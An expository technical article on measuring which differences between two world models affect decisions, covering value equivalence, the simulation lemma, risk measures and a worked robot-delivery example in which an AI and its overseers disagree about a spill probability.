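# Measuring Which Differences Between World Models Matter for Decisions

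## What a world model is and when two of them differ in a way that matters

A world model takes the current situation and an action an agent could take, and predicts the next situation, usually as a set of probabilities. It often also predicts a reward, which scores how good the outcome is. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to predict the results of a plan before carrying it out. People have world models too, in the loose sense that an engineer who forbids a manoeuvre expects it to lead to something bad.

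Two world models of the same setting nearly always differ somewhere, but most of the differences don't affect what the agent should do. A few determine the right action, and the practical problem is to identify them, preferably before anyone acts.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates a broad reading of "world model" from a narrow one. On the broad reading, anything that generates plausible futures counts, including a video generator. On the narrow reading, a world model has to support questions about what would happen if the agent took certain actions, and how good that would be. Only the narrow reading involves decisions, so it is the one that matters for comparing models by their effect on decisions. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists three marks of such a model: its predictions depend on the specific action,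 it can run forward over many steps, and its output is used for something else, such as planning or a safety check. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that predicting a plausible future does not show that the model responds correctly to a robot's interventions or that it improves any decision.

A world model's overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of how useful it is for decisions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a model's skill at predicting one step ahead did not always go with good control of the task. They called this problem objective mismatch, because the model is trained to predict accurately but the user wants good actions. Murphy (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning* how it can happen. A model of limited capacity that learns from images may spend that capacity on the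 background, which fills most of the picture, and miss the small moving object that the controller needs to track. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) reviewed 46 papers that propose remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. A *state* s describes the situation fully enough that knowing what happened earlier would not improve predictions of what comes next. In each state the agent picks an *action* a. The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the *reward* r(s, a) is a number that scores taking action a in state s. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) define a model as consisting only of the rewards and transition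 probabilities. In many comparisons, the two models have the same rewards and differ only in their transition probabilities.

A *policy* π(a | s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a course of events with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the *return* is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that still count, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. γ can be 1 for a task of known, finite length.

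The *value* V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. One computes it by repeating a *Bellman update*, which takes any provisional set of values and replaces each with the expected reward now plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

new V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Murphy uses a row of cells with a reward of 1 for reaching the far end. If γ = 0.9, the policy always moves towards the reward, and all values start at zero, the first update gives the cell next to the goal a value of 1. The second gives the cell behind it 0.9, and the third gives the one behind that 0.81. In a row of three cells, further updates change nothing.

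A world model affects a value only through P and r in the Bellman update. Grimm and colleagues therefore call two models value equivalent, for given policies and value functions, if they yield the same updates.

Taking the best action in each state, instead of averaging over the policy's actions, gives the value V*(s) of the best possible policy. *Regret* is what a policy loses by comparison:

regret = V*(s) − V(s)

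### Comparing with reality and comparing with another model

Most of the technical literature compares a learned model with the true environment. Wei and colleagues, for instance, label each policy's value with the model that produced that value, so that the difference between the learned model's value and the environment's value is an error. In principle, one can measure that error by running the policy in the environment and adding up the rewards.

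Often, when two world models differ, nobody can yet tell which is wrong. For example, two forecasters, or an AI system and the people who supervise it, may disagree about an event that is rare or too harmful to cause as a test.

The mathematics for comparing a model with the true one mostly applies to any two models. Grimm and colleagues define value equivalence between any two models, and only then let one of them be the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) likewise defines model exploitation as a relation between two models, which holds when they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Both relations are symmetric.

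Regret now has two versions, one for each model that might turn out to be right, and they can be very different. Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a mistake they share doesn't show up in any measure of the difference between them. But the comparison needs no experiment in the world, so one can make it before the agent acts.

### The delivery example

A robot has to carry a container of chemicals across a building. The slow route is worth 8 for certain. The fast route is worth 10 if the container arrives intact and −100 if the chemicals spill. The robot's AI and its overseers, the people responsible for checking and correcting it, agree on these values but disagree about two probabilities. The chance of a spill on the fast route is 1% in the AI's model and 5% in the overseers' model. The chance that a lamp in the corridor will be on is 50% in the AI's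 model and 90% in the overseers' model. The lamp affects neither the delivery nor its value.

The trip is a single step, so γ can be 1, and the value of a route is the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. With a spill probability of p, the fast route is worth

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

At 1% that comes to 8.9, which is more than 8, so the AI takes the fast route. At 5% it comes to 4.5, so the overseers would take the slow one. The two routes are equally good when 10 − 110p = 8, which gives p = 2/110, or about 1.8%. Any two spill rates on opposite sides of 1.8% lead to different choices.

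If the lamp and the spill are independent, the two models' full predictions for the fast route look like this:

| Outcome | Value | AI's model | Overseers' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered, lamp on | 10 | 49.5% | 85.5% |
| Delivered, lamp off | 10 | 49.5% | 9.5% |
| Spilled, lamp on | −100 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Spilled, lamp off | −100 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The lamp accounts for nearly all of the difference between the last two columns. The models are 40 percentage points apart on the lamp and 4 points apart on the spill, so the lamp contributes a hundred times as much squared error. A standard summary is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it is 0.40, for the event that the lamp is off. If the overseers came to agree that the spill rate is 1%, the two sides would choose the same route, but the distance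 would still be 0.40. A general measure of disagreement can therefore stay the same when the only difference that affects the decision disappears.

*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) reproduces the lamp example in a controlled experiment. Its test world is an 8×8 grid with a key and a locked door, described by six variables that are relevant to the task and six that are not. Adding noise to an irrelevant variable increases its squared error as much as adding the same noise to any other variable would, but does not affect the decision.

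Finding the point where a choice changes is an old technique in medical decision analysis. *Optimal sequence of tests for the mediastinal staging*, a study of how to investigate lung cancer, varies each uncertain parameter in steps across its plausible range to find "thresholds of strategy change", the values at which the best strategy changes. It then identifies the parameters whose estimates lie closest to a threshold. With one disputed number and two options, as in the delivery example, a line of algebra finds the threshold.

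A threshold holds only for the payoffs used to calculate it. If a spill costs 1,000 instead of 100, the choice flips at about 0.2%, so both sides take the slow route despite disagreeing about the spill rate. If it costs 20, both take the fast route. Spill rates of 1% and 5% lead to different choices only if a spill costs between 30 and 190. Anyone unsure of the payoffs should therefore recompute the threshold across the range they find credible. If the threshold crosses one of the disputed rates, whether the disagreement matters depends on the payoffs as much as on the models.

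### Three senses of "matters"

Suppose the spill rate in the AI's model were 2% instead of 1%. The fast route would then be worth 7.8 under the AI's model and 4.5 under the overseers', a gap of 3.3, but both sides would still take the slow route. Whether that disagreement matters depends on how we define "matters".

In the weakest sense, a difference matters if it *changes a value*. The gap between 2% and 5% changes a value, but the lamp does not. In a stricter sense, a difference matters if it *changes a choice*, as the gap between 1% and 5% does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes much the same distinction between cardinal measures, which concern the size of an error in value, and ordinal measures, which concern how a model ranks policies.

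A changed choice may still make little difference to the outcome. Spill rates of 1.7% and 1.9% fall on either side of the threshold, so the robot takes a different route at each. But the fast route is worth 8.13 at the lower rate and 7.91 at the higher, so the wrong choice loses at most 0.13. In the strictest sense, therefore, a difference matters if it *changes the outcome by more than a stated tolerance*. Felli and Hazen (1998) argued for this standard in medicine in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*. The sensitivity measures then in use reflected how likely a decision was to change, but not how much the patient stood to gain or lose, which was often little. Felli and Hazen concluded that such measures can dramatically overstate how sensitive a decision is.

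The table below compares the cases at a tolerance of 0.5. The loss is the regret from acting on one model's choice when the other model is right. Either model could be the right one, and the table gives the larger of the two regrets.

| Disagreement | Gap in value of fast route | Choices (AI, overseers) | Largest loss | Matters in which sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, 50% against 90% | 0 | no effect | 0 | none |
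| Spill, 2% against 5% | 3.3 | slow, slow | 0 | value |
| Spill, 1.7% against 1.9% | 0.22 | fast, slow | 0.13 | value, choice |
| Spill, 1% against 5% | 4.4 | fast, slow | 3.5 | value, choice, outcome |

Using the larger figure is a choice. In the last row, if the overseers are right, the AI's fast route loses 8 − 4.5 = 3.5. If the AI is right, the overseers' slow route loses only 8.9 − 8 = 0.9. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also allows for a tolerance, because users may not care about small reversals, but its definition requires the gap to exceed the tolerance under both models. With a tolerance of 1, the delivery example would not meet that definition, because the AI's model puts the gap at only 0.9, even though the overseers expect to lose 3.5. When one of the possible mistakes is a chemical spill, it is safer to use the larger figure.

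A difference that changes only a value can also come to matter if the available options change. If the slow route is closed but the robot can wait until tomorrow, for a value of 5, the fast route is the better choice at a spill rate of 2%, where its value is 7.8, but waiting is better at 5%. The disagreement about the spill rate, which previously didn't affect the choice, now does. Yu and colleagues point out that a model's fidelity is meaningful only relative to a declared set of policies, values and outcomes, and the same is true of whether a disagreement is harmless.

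Comparing larger models therefore begins by declaring which policies and which values the two models must agree on. The next step is to bound how much harm a prediction error can do. Individual states can then be compared with bisimulation metrics, which count two states as close if they yield similar rewards and lead to similar states later. When the transition probabilities are unavailable and there are only data, one can estimate a value-weighted model error, then find the parts of the prediction on which the decision depends. After that, one can check whether the two models rank policies in the same order and work out what settling a disagreement would be worth. An AI and its overseers are harder to compare because neither side's model is written down in a table like the one above. Somebody has to find out what each of them predicts before sorting their disagreements into harmless and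 dangerous ones, and it helps to ask who is right about the spill rate only after that. The remaining question is how much such measures can establish.

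## Choosing the policies and values on which two models must agree

Whether the two models' disagreement about the fast route matters depends on which routes the robot might take and what people care about. The two spill rates would make no difference if nobody minded a spill. The lamp would matter if somebody had to pay for the corridor's electricity. So before comparing two models, one has to list the policies people might follow and the functions they might use to score the resulting states. Without these lists, one can only test whether the models are identical, and almost every pair of models would fail that test.

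### Value equivalence

Let Π be a list of policies and 𝒱 a list of functions, each of which gives every state a number. In the definition by Grimm and colleagues, two models are value equivalent with respect to Π and 𝒱 if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every policy π in Π and every function v in 𝒱

Here T_π v is the result of one Bellman update of v under policy π in the first model, and T̃_π v is the result of the same update in the second. The two results must match in every state. Each function v can assign any numbers to the states and need not be the true value of any policy.

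To check the definition, we perform the update in both models for each policy and function and compare the results state by state. In the delivery example, all the payoff comes at the end, so the update at the start is the average of the function over the possible outcomes. The table gives these averages for three functions, assuming the lamp behaves the same way on both routes.

| Function | Policy | AI's model | Overseers' model |
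|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed payoffs (8, 10 or −100) | always slow | 8 | 8 |
| Agreed payoffs (8, 10 or −100) | always fast | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| 1 if the chemicals spill, otherwise 0 | always slow | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if the chemicals spill, otherwise 0 | always fast | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1 if the lamp is on, otherwise 0 | either | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With the agreed payoffs, the models are value equivalent for the policy "always slow" but not for "always fast". They are also not value equivalent for a policy that takes the fast route one time in a thousand, although the gap is only 0.0044. If the list includes the lamp function, they are not value equivalent for any policy.

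### What a longer list does

Adding a policy or a function to the lists on which two models must agree can turn agreement into disagreement but never the reverse. Grimm and colleagues show that the set of models equivalent to a given model shrinks as these lists grow. Once the lists include every policy and every function, only an exact copy of that model is left.

Two models that agree on the listed policies and functions also agree on many that are not listed. If the models have the same rewards and agree on two functions, they agree on every weighted sum of those functions, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This holds only for weights that add up to 1 if the rewards differ. For example, if the AI and its overseers agreed on the spill function in the table, they would agree about the fast route for any payoffs that depend only on whether there is a spill, so they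 would not need to settle those payoffs first. Two models that agree on "always slow" and "always fast" also agree on every mixture of the two, even if the proportions vary from state to state. A list that includes, for each action, the policy of always taking it therefore covers all policies.

How much freedom do the lists leave? Suppose the rewards are known, and write |S| for the number of states and |A| for the number of actions. A full set of transition probabilities has (|S| − 1)|S||A| free numbers. For m policies and k functions, none of which is a combination of the others, Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models has a dimension of at most

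|S|(|S||A| − mk)

To apply this to the delivery example, leave out the lamp and treat the slow route's lower payoff as a cost of 2 for taking it. That leaves three states (start, delivered and spilled) and two actions. Each of the six pairs of state and action has a probability distribution over three next states, which takes two numbers to specify, so there are 12 free numbers in all. The bound is 3(6 − mk):

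| | 1 function | 2 functions | 3 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 policy | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 policies | 12 | 6 | 0 |

A bound of 12 or more restricts nothing, so the formula is informative only when mk is greater than |A|. The bound is also often loose, because it ignores that probabilities add up to 1. For example, with "always slow" as the only policy and all three functions, the bound is 9 but the real figure is 6, because the lists fix everything about the slow action and nothing about the fast one. Adding more functions would not change this without a policy that uses the fast action.

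The theory also suggests how to choose the value functions. If a planner starts from a known function and every update stays within a smaller family of functions, two models that agree on that family will give the planner the same result. If an agent can represent values only as weighted sums of certain features, agreement on those features is enough. When neither condition holds, one can sample policies and use their value functions, as Grimm and colleagues did in some of their experiments.

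*VPFlow* (2026), a method for planning towards a goal, treats two predicted states as equivalent if the value function for that goal gives them the same score. The value function for another goal may give them different scores, so whether the two states count as equivalent depends on which value function is chosen.

### Why the model that fits best can be the wrong one

People usually fit a model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model in some family that makes the observed data most probable. Maximum likelihood may choose a model that is not value equivalent to the true one, even when the family contains one that is.

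An example adapted from Grimm and colleagues has three states. The agent gets a reward of 1 each time it arrives in the first state. It always returns there from the second and third states, so the only choice that matters is between actions a and b in the first state. The better action is the one more likely to keep it there. Every model in the family gives the first and third states equal probability.

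| Probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Value equivalent | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

Maximum likelihood gets the second state's probability right and splits the remaining probability evenly. This lowers the predicted chance of staying under action a to 0.3, so b looks better. The value-equivalent model gets the probabilities of the second and third states badly wrong, but it still leads to the right action because those states are equally valuable.

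In the original version, action a keeps the agent in the first state 60% of the time, but models in the family can assign this a probability of at most 50%. The closest model still leads to choosing a, while maximum likelihood still leads to choosing b. With γ = 0.9, choosing b reduces the value of the first state from about 7.1 to 6.1.

Grimm and colleagues also found that models fitted for value equivalence led to better policies than models fitted by maximum likelihood in a grid of four rooms, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task, especially when the models had little capacity. So when two models disagree, the one that fits past data better is not necessarily safer to plan with.

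### Proper value equivalence

The original definition can be stricter than planning requires. If the list includes every function, it includes the lamp function, and two models that differ only about the lamp then fail. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed the need to choose functions at all. Two models are *proper value equivalent* for a list of policies if each policy has the same true value in both:

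V_π(s) = Ṽ_π(s) for every policy π in Π and every state s

This is the limit of applying the Bellman update repeatedly, since the updates converge to the policy's true value from any starting function. Models now pass if they differ only in features, such as the lamp, that don't affect any listed policy's value.

Checking whether two models agree on a policy's value requires computing that value in only one of them. After computing it in the first model, one applies a single Bellman update for the policy using the second model. If the update changes nothing and the discount factor γ is less than 1, the policy has the same value in both models.

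Grimm and colleagues prove that if two models are proper value equivalent for all deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state, then any policy that is optimal in one model is optimal in the other. The list need not include policies that randomise, even though the models may give some of them different values. But there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, which is over a million with two actions and 20 states. Leaving out even one can break the guarantee if it is the best policy in one of the models. In the delivery example, a list containing only "always slow" leaves out the AI's best policy.

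Someone comparing two known models can use a much shorter list if they can find the best policy in each. If the models agree on the values of just those two policies, each policy is optimal in both models. Suppose the models are A and B. A's best policy is worth at least as much as B's best policy in A, and at most as much in B. Since each policy has the same value in both models, the two policies must be equally valuable.

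Failing the test proves much less than passing it, because models that fail can still lead to the same decision. For example, models with spill rates of 2% and 5% fail the test, but both lead to the slow route. Exact equivalence detects differences that change a value, which is the weakest sense in which a difference can matter.

### Agreement within a tolerance

Two separately built models will almost never give exactly equal values. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) replaces the equalities with a tolerance ε. Two models are approximately proper value equivalent if the values they give each listed policy differ by at most ε in every state. If the list contains every policy and one model is right, acting on the other model's best policy loses at most 2ε.

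The factor of 2 arises because a model may undervalue the best policy by up to ε and overvalue the policy chosen using that model by up to ε. The loss is therefore at most the sum of the gaps for those two policies. In the delivery example, the largest gap is 4.4, for the fast route, so 2ε is 8.8. The gap for the slow route is 0, so adding the two gaps gives a tighter limit of 4.4. The larger of the two actual losses is 3.5.

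For longer problems, it is often easier to compare updates than full values. Suppose that k updates in the two models differ by at most ε, and that the functions on the list are estimates of the policies' values with errors of at most e. Grimm and colleagues prove that

loss ≤ 2(ε + 2γᵏe) / (1 − γᵏ)

When the value estimates are poor, comparing the models over several updates at once can give a much stronger guarantee. With γ = 0.9, k = 1, ε = 0.1 and perfect value estimates, the loss is at most 2. If the value estimates are off by 0.5, this limit rises to 20. Comparing ten updates instead of one lets a difference between the models of 0.1 per update grow to about 0.65, but it also discounts the errors in the value estimates more heavily, and the limit falls to about 3.1.

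A longer list can make a model worse for planning if the model must be trained to match it. Grimm and colleagues trained models of limited capacity on the four-room grid and found that the weakest sometimes planned better with fewer functions to match, because they could match those few more accurately. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) make a related trade-off explicit in *Deciding What to Model*. Their method looks for the simplest model that keeps the loss within a chosen limit, or for the best model that a given capacity allows. When one is only comparing two existing models, extra functions use up no capacity and mainly add computing time.

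### When the average is not enough

These definitions all compare expected values, and very different predictions can have the same expected value. For example, a third model in which the fast route is certain to be worth 4.5 is value equivalent to the overseers' model, even though it includes no spill.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to avoid disasters as well as do well on average. A common way to express that aim is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over only the worst outcomes. For example, CVaR at 5% is the average return in the worst 5% of cases.

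| Prediction | Average | Worst 10% | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route, 1% spill (AI) | 8.9 | −1 | −12 |
| Fast route, 5% spill (overseers) | 4.5 | −45 | −100 |
| Certain outcome worth 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Slow route | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Suppose the slow route is closed and the only alternative to the fast route is a courier worth 4 for certain. Judged by its average outcome, the fast route is better than the courier under both the overseers' model and the third model. Judged by its worst 10% of outcomes, it is still better under the third model but far worse under the overseers' model.

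Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that proper value equivalence guarantees optimal planning only for aims that depend on the expected return alone. In their example, one action's return is spread evenly between −2 and 2 in the true environment but is exactly 0 in the model. The averages match, so a risk-averse agent planning with the model has no reason to avoid the action. They also show that the possible loss grows with the degree of risk aversion.

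The complete remedy is *distribution equivalence*, which requires each policy to have the same full distribution of returns in both models. Kastner and colleagues prove that this is enough for any measure of risk, but learning such a model is impractical because a distribution can have infinitely many details to match. Their practical version matches a chosen set of statistics and guarantees optimal planning for any risk measure that is a weighted sum of them. For instance, someone who penalises variance needs the models to agree on the mean and the variance.

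This guarantee doesn't cover CVaR, because CVaR is not a weighted sum of the mean and variance. In three small test environments, planning for CVaR at 50% still gave better results in models that matched the first two moments than in models that matched only the mean. In a simulated options market, adding a model that matched two moments to an existing method improved results for CVaR levels below about 80%.

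Caring about risk can also make a disagreement harmless. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), a paper on motion planning, works out CVaR for two possible outcomes. If the bad one has probability p, and p is below the CVaR level τ, it gets a weight of p/τ. At a level of 5%, the spill gets a weight of 0.2 in the AI's model and 1 in the overseers' model, where p equals τ. The fast route's CVaR is then −12 in the AI's model and −100 in the overseers'. Both are below the slow route's 8, so both sides would take the slow route. The disagreement between 1% and 5% changed the choice when both sides used the average, but it doesn't when they use CVaR. Other recent work is more about planning than comparing models. For example, *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) scores planners by how far they fall short on CVaR.

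### Writing the choice down

Whether two models are equivalent depends on so many choices that a bare claim of agreement is hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues propose that anyone who presents a world model should declare a *decision contract*. The short form lists the tasks, the policies, the available actions, the horizon and how the decision-maker will use the model. The full form adds the variables that determine whether an outcome is good, where the model will run, what data it may learn from and how it reports uncertainty.

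Their contract is for evaluating one model. To compare two, it helps to state the payoffs separately and to add a measure of risk and a tolerance. For the delivery example, the main entries might be:

| Entry | Delivery example |
|---|---|
| Task | One trip across the building with a container of chemicals |
| Policies | Always slow, always fast and any mixture |
| Actions | Choice of route at the start |
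| Use | Planning the trip |
| Variables that count | Whether the chemicals spill, and which route the robot takes |
| Horizon | One step, γ = 1 |
| Payoffs | 8 for slow; 10 or −100 for fast |
| Risk measure | Average |
| Tolerance | A loss of 0.5 |

Under this contract, the lamp is irrelevant, but the difference between spill rates of 1% and 5% matters. Changing the risk measure to CVaR at 5% would make that difference harmless too, so evaluators should fill in the table before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who wants the models to agree can look for a contract under which they do. Yu and colleagues similarly want researchers to register pass marks in advance. Everyone in this example accepts the same payoffs, but when an AI and its overseers disagree about them, someone also has to decide whose to use.

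### Signs that the list was too narrow

The clearest sign that a difference matters is a policy that looks good in one model and does badly elsewhere. Yu and colleagues recommend testing four groups of policies: those that produced the training data, a fixed set ranging from weak to strong, some that lead to unfamiliar situations, and some that an optimiser found by searching inside the model. The last group matters most here, because an optimiser tends to find the places where the model is too optimistic. Their *exploitability gap* is the model's predicted value for such a policy minus its real value. If the policy can't be tested in reality, one can test it in the other model instead. The gap for the AI's best policy is then 4.4, which testing only "always slow" would have missed. Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty works whose models are plausibly used for decisions and found essentially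 none that reported an exploitability gap.

Another sign is that agreement gets worse as the policies become less familiar. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested for this in MuZero, a game-playing program whose training encourages value equivalence. It compared the true values with those predicted by the learned models of 20 to 30 copies trained on each of three tasks. The errors grew as the tested policy differed more from the policy that had collected the data, which limited how much planning could improve on that original policy. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its search favours familiar actions, for which its model is more accurate.

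Even very close agreement between models can mislead if the test covers the wrong cases. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a model that matched the correct predictions to within a billionth in every case tested. Planning with it still captured almost none of the available return, because the test had missed the part of the environment that mattered.

One can look for such gaps before anyone acts by holding back some policies and functions, choosing a tolerance on the rest, and measuring the largest difference between the models on those held back. If that difference is much larger than the tolerance, the original list was too narrow. The held-back policies should include ones that are not possible now but could become so. For example, if the list covered only the robot's slow route and that route closes, agreement on the list doesn't show whether the models agree about any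 trip the robot can still make.

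## Bounding the harm from errors in prediction

Comparing two models policy by policy takes a lot of computation when there are many policies. It takes less computation to measure how far apart the models' single-step predictions are and convert that distance into a limit on how much value could be lost. This requires only the two sets of transition probabilities, the range of the rewards and the discount factor, and the limit applies to every policy.

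### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma converts a bound on a model's prediction errors into a bound on the harm they cause. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to study exploration, where an agent has to judge how far to trust a model built from a limited number of visits to each state.

Suppose two models have the same rewards, all between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between their predictions of the next state, over all states and actions. Fix a policy, and let V and Ṽ be its values in the two models. P and P̃ are the chances of moving from s to s′ under that policy. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

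V(s) − Ṽ(s) = γ [ Σ P(s′) V(s′) − Σ P̃(s′) Ṽ(s′) ]

Adding and subtracting Σ P̃(s′) V(s′) splits this in two:

V(s) − Ṽ(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − P̃(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̃(s′) [V(s′) − Ṽ(s′)]

The first term is the effect of one step of disagreement. If two distributions are δ apart, the averages they give to any function differ by at most δ times the function's range. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the first term is at most γδ/(1−γ). The second term is the gap carried back from later states. If D is the largest gap in any state, the second term is at most γD. So D ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the usual form of the lemma:

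D ≤ γδ / (1−γ)²

The horizon enters twice because the models can disagree at every step, and each disagreement can affect all the rewards that follow.

### The tight form

In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) point out that this argument adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, without limit. At δ = 0.04, the total passes 100% after 25 steps, which is impossible.

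Their proof tracks the overlap instead, meaning the probability that the two models assign in common. At least a fraction 1−δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1−δ)ᵗ is left after t steps. Only the remaining probability can produce a difference in reward, and that difference is at most 1. Adding up the discounted differences gives

D ≤ Σₜ γᵗ [1 − (1−δ)ᵗ] = γδ / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−δ)))

The table compares the two forms at δ = 0.04.

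| Effective horizon | Largest possible value | Usual form | Tight form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 15.2 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 396 | 80 |

At a horizon of 100, the usual form of the bound is useless once δ passes about 1%, because it then rises above 100, the most any value can be.

The tight form is the best bound that uses δ alone, because some pairs of models reach it. Suppose the robot earns 1 per trip until its first spill, which ends the job. With γ = 0.99, the job is worth 100 if the robot never spills and 20 if it spills on 4% of trips, a gap of 80. Most pairs with the same δ have a smaller gap. For example, spill rates of 1% and 5% also differ by 0.04, but the job is worth 50 and 17, a gap of 33.

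If the rewards also differ by up to ε, Lobel and Parr's bound becomes 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε)/(1−γ(1−δ)). For a task of exactly H steps with equal rewards and no discounting, their bound is H − [1 − (1−δ)ᴴ]/δ. For 100 steps at δ = 0.04, this is 75, compared with 198 from the older argument.

To use the lemma on two real models:

1. Rescale the rewards to run from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the total variation distance for every state and action that the listed policies might involve, and take the largest as δ.
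3. Apply the tight form and double the result to get a limit on the loss.
4. Convert back to the original units and compare the answer with the tolerance.

Because of the doubling, long horizons require very close agreement between the two models. At a horizon of 100 and δ = 0.04, the limit on the loss is 160, which is again uninformative. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 out of 100, the models' predictions would have to be within about 0.05 percentage points of each other everywhere. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* addresses the reverse question of how long a horizon is safe for a given δ.

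Because δ is a maximum, one badly predicted state can determine the bound, even if the agent rarely visits it. It helps to check which state and action produced the maximum before interpreting the bound.

### Why a large bound proves little

The delivery takes a single step, so the bound on the gap for the fast route is the distance between the two full predictions times the range of the payoffs. The distance is 0.40 and the payoffs run from −100 to 10, so the bound is 0.40 × 110 = 44, ten times the true gap of 4.4.

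The bound is loose only because the models include the lamp. The AI's prediction gives "delivered, lamp off" 40 percentage points more probability than the overseers' prediction does. In the overseers' prediction, 36 of those points go to "delivered, lamp on", which is worth the same, and 4 go to "spilled, lamp on", which is worth 110 less. The true gap is therefore 0.04 × 110 = 4.4, but the bound is calculated as if all 40 points moved from the best outcome to the worst. If we leave the lamp out of both models, the distance falls to 0.04 and the bound equals the true gap.

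Very different disagreements can therefore have the same bound:

| Lamp (AI, overseers) | Spill (AI, overseers) | Distance | Bound on gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 90% | 1%, 1% | 0.40 | 44 | 0 |
| 50%, 90% | 1%, 5% | 0.40 | 44 | 4.4 |
| 50%, 50% | 1%, 41% | 0.40 | 44 | 44 |

If the bound is below the tolerance, the difference is harmless for the payoffs and horizon used, but it may also be harmless when the bound is above the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5, the doubled bound is low enough only if the two models of the delivery are within about 0.0023 of each other. Few pairs of separately built models would be that close, so in practice the check is best for quickly dismissing very small differences.

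An exact version of the lemma shows where the information goes missing. Jamieson, in *CSE 542*, a course on statistical reinforcement learning, writes the difference between a policy's values in the two models as

γ (I − γP̃)⁻¹ (P − P̃) V

In words, one adds up the discounted gaps between the two models' expected values of the next state, at each step along the course of events that the second model predicts. An error in the probabilities affects the sum only through its product with V, so errors about the lamp contribute nothing. The simulation lemma replaces that product with its worst case, so it can be applied without knowing V, but the resulting bound can be very loose.

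### Wasserstein distance

Total variation depends only on how much probability must move to turn one prediction into the other, while Wasserstein distance also depends on how far it moves. To compute the Wasserstein distance, multiply each amount of probability moved by the distance between the two states, add up the results, and take the smallest total over all ways of turning one prediction into the other. If the value changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, the two predictions' average values differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance.

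In the delivery example, the distance between a spill and a safe delivery is 1, and the distance between the lamp being on and off can vary. If two outcomes differ in both ways, the distance between them is the sum. L is then 110, because a spill lowers the value by 110.

| Cost of switching the lamp | Wasserstein distance | Bound on gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 48.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 8.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 4.84 |
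| 0 | 0.04 | 4.4 |

A sensible cost brings the bound down almost to the true gap, but a careless one pushes it above the 44 that total variation gives. Setting the lamp's cost close to zero assumes that the lamp hardly matters. If that assumption is wrong, L has to be large. For instance, if somebody has to pay for the electricity, two states that differ only in the lamp have different values, and if the cost between them is zero, no finite L works.

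*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a robot picking up a block. Two models misplace the block by the same distance, but in perpendicular directions. A two-fingered gripper can still grasp the block after one error but not the other. Straight-line distance penalizes both errors equally, so the user has to increase the penalty for errors in the sensitive direction. Some distances use the rewards to set the penalty.

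Wasserstein distance is most useful when states are continuous. Suppose one model predicts that a robot will move exactly 1 metre and another predicts 1.01 metres. The total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, because the predictions have no outcome in common. It would also be 1 if the second model predicted 50 metres. The Wasserstein distance between the predictions of 1 and 1.01 metres is 0.01 metres. If the value changes by at most 5 per metre, the expected values differ by at most 0.05. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses a similar example to argue for Wasserstein distance.

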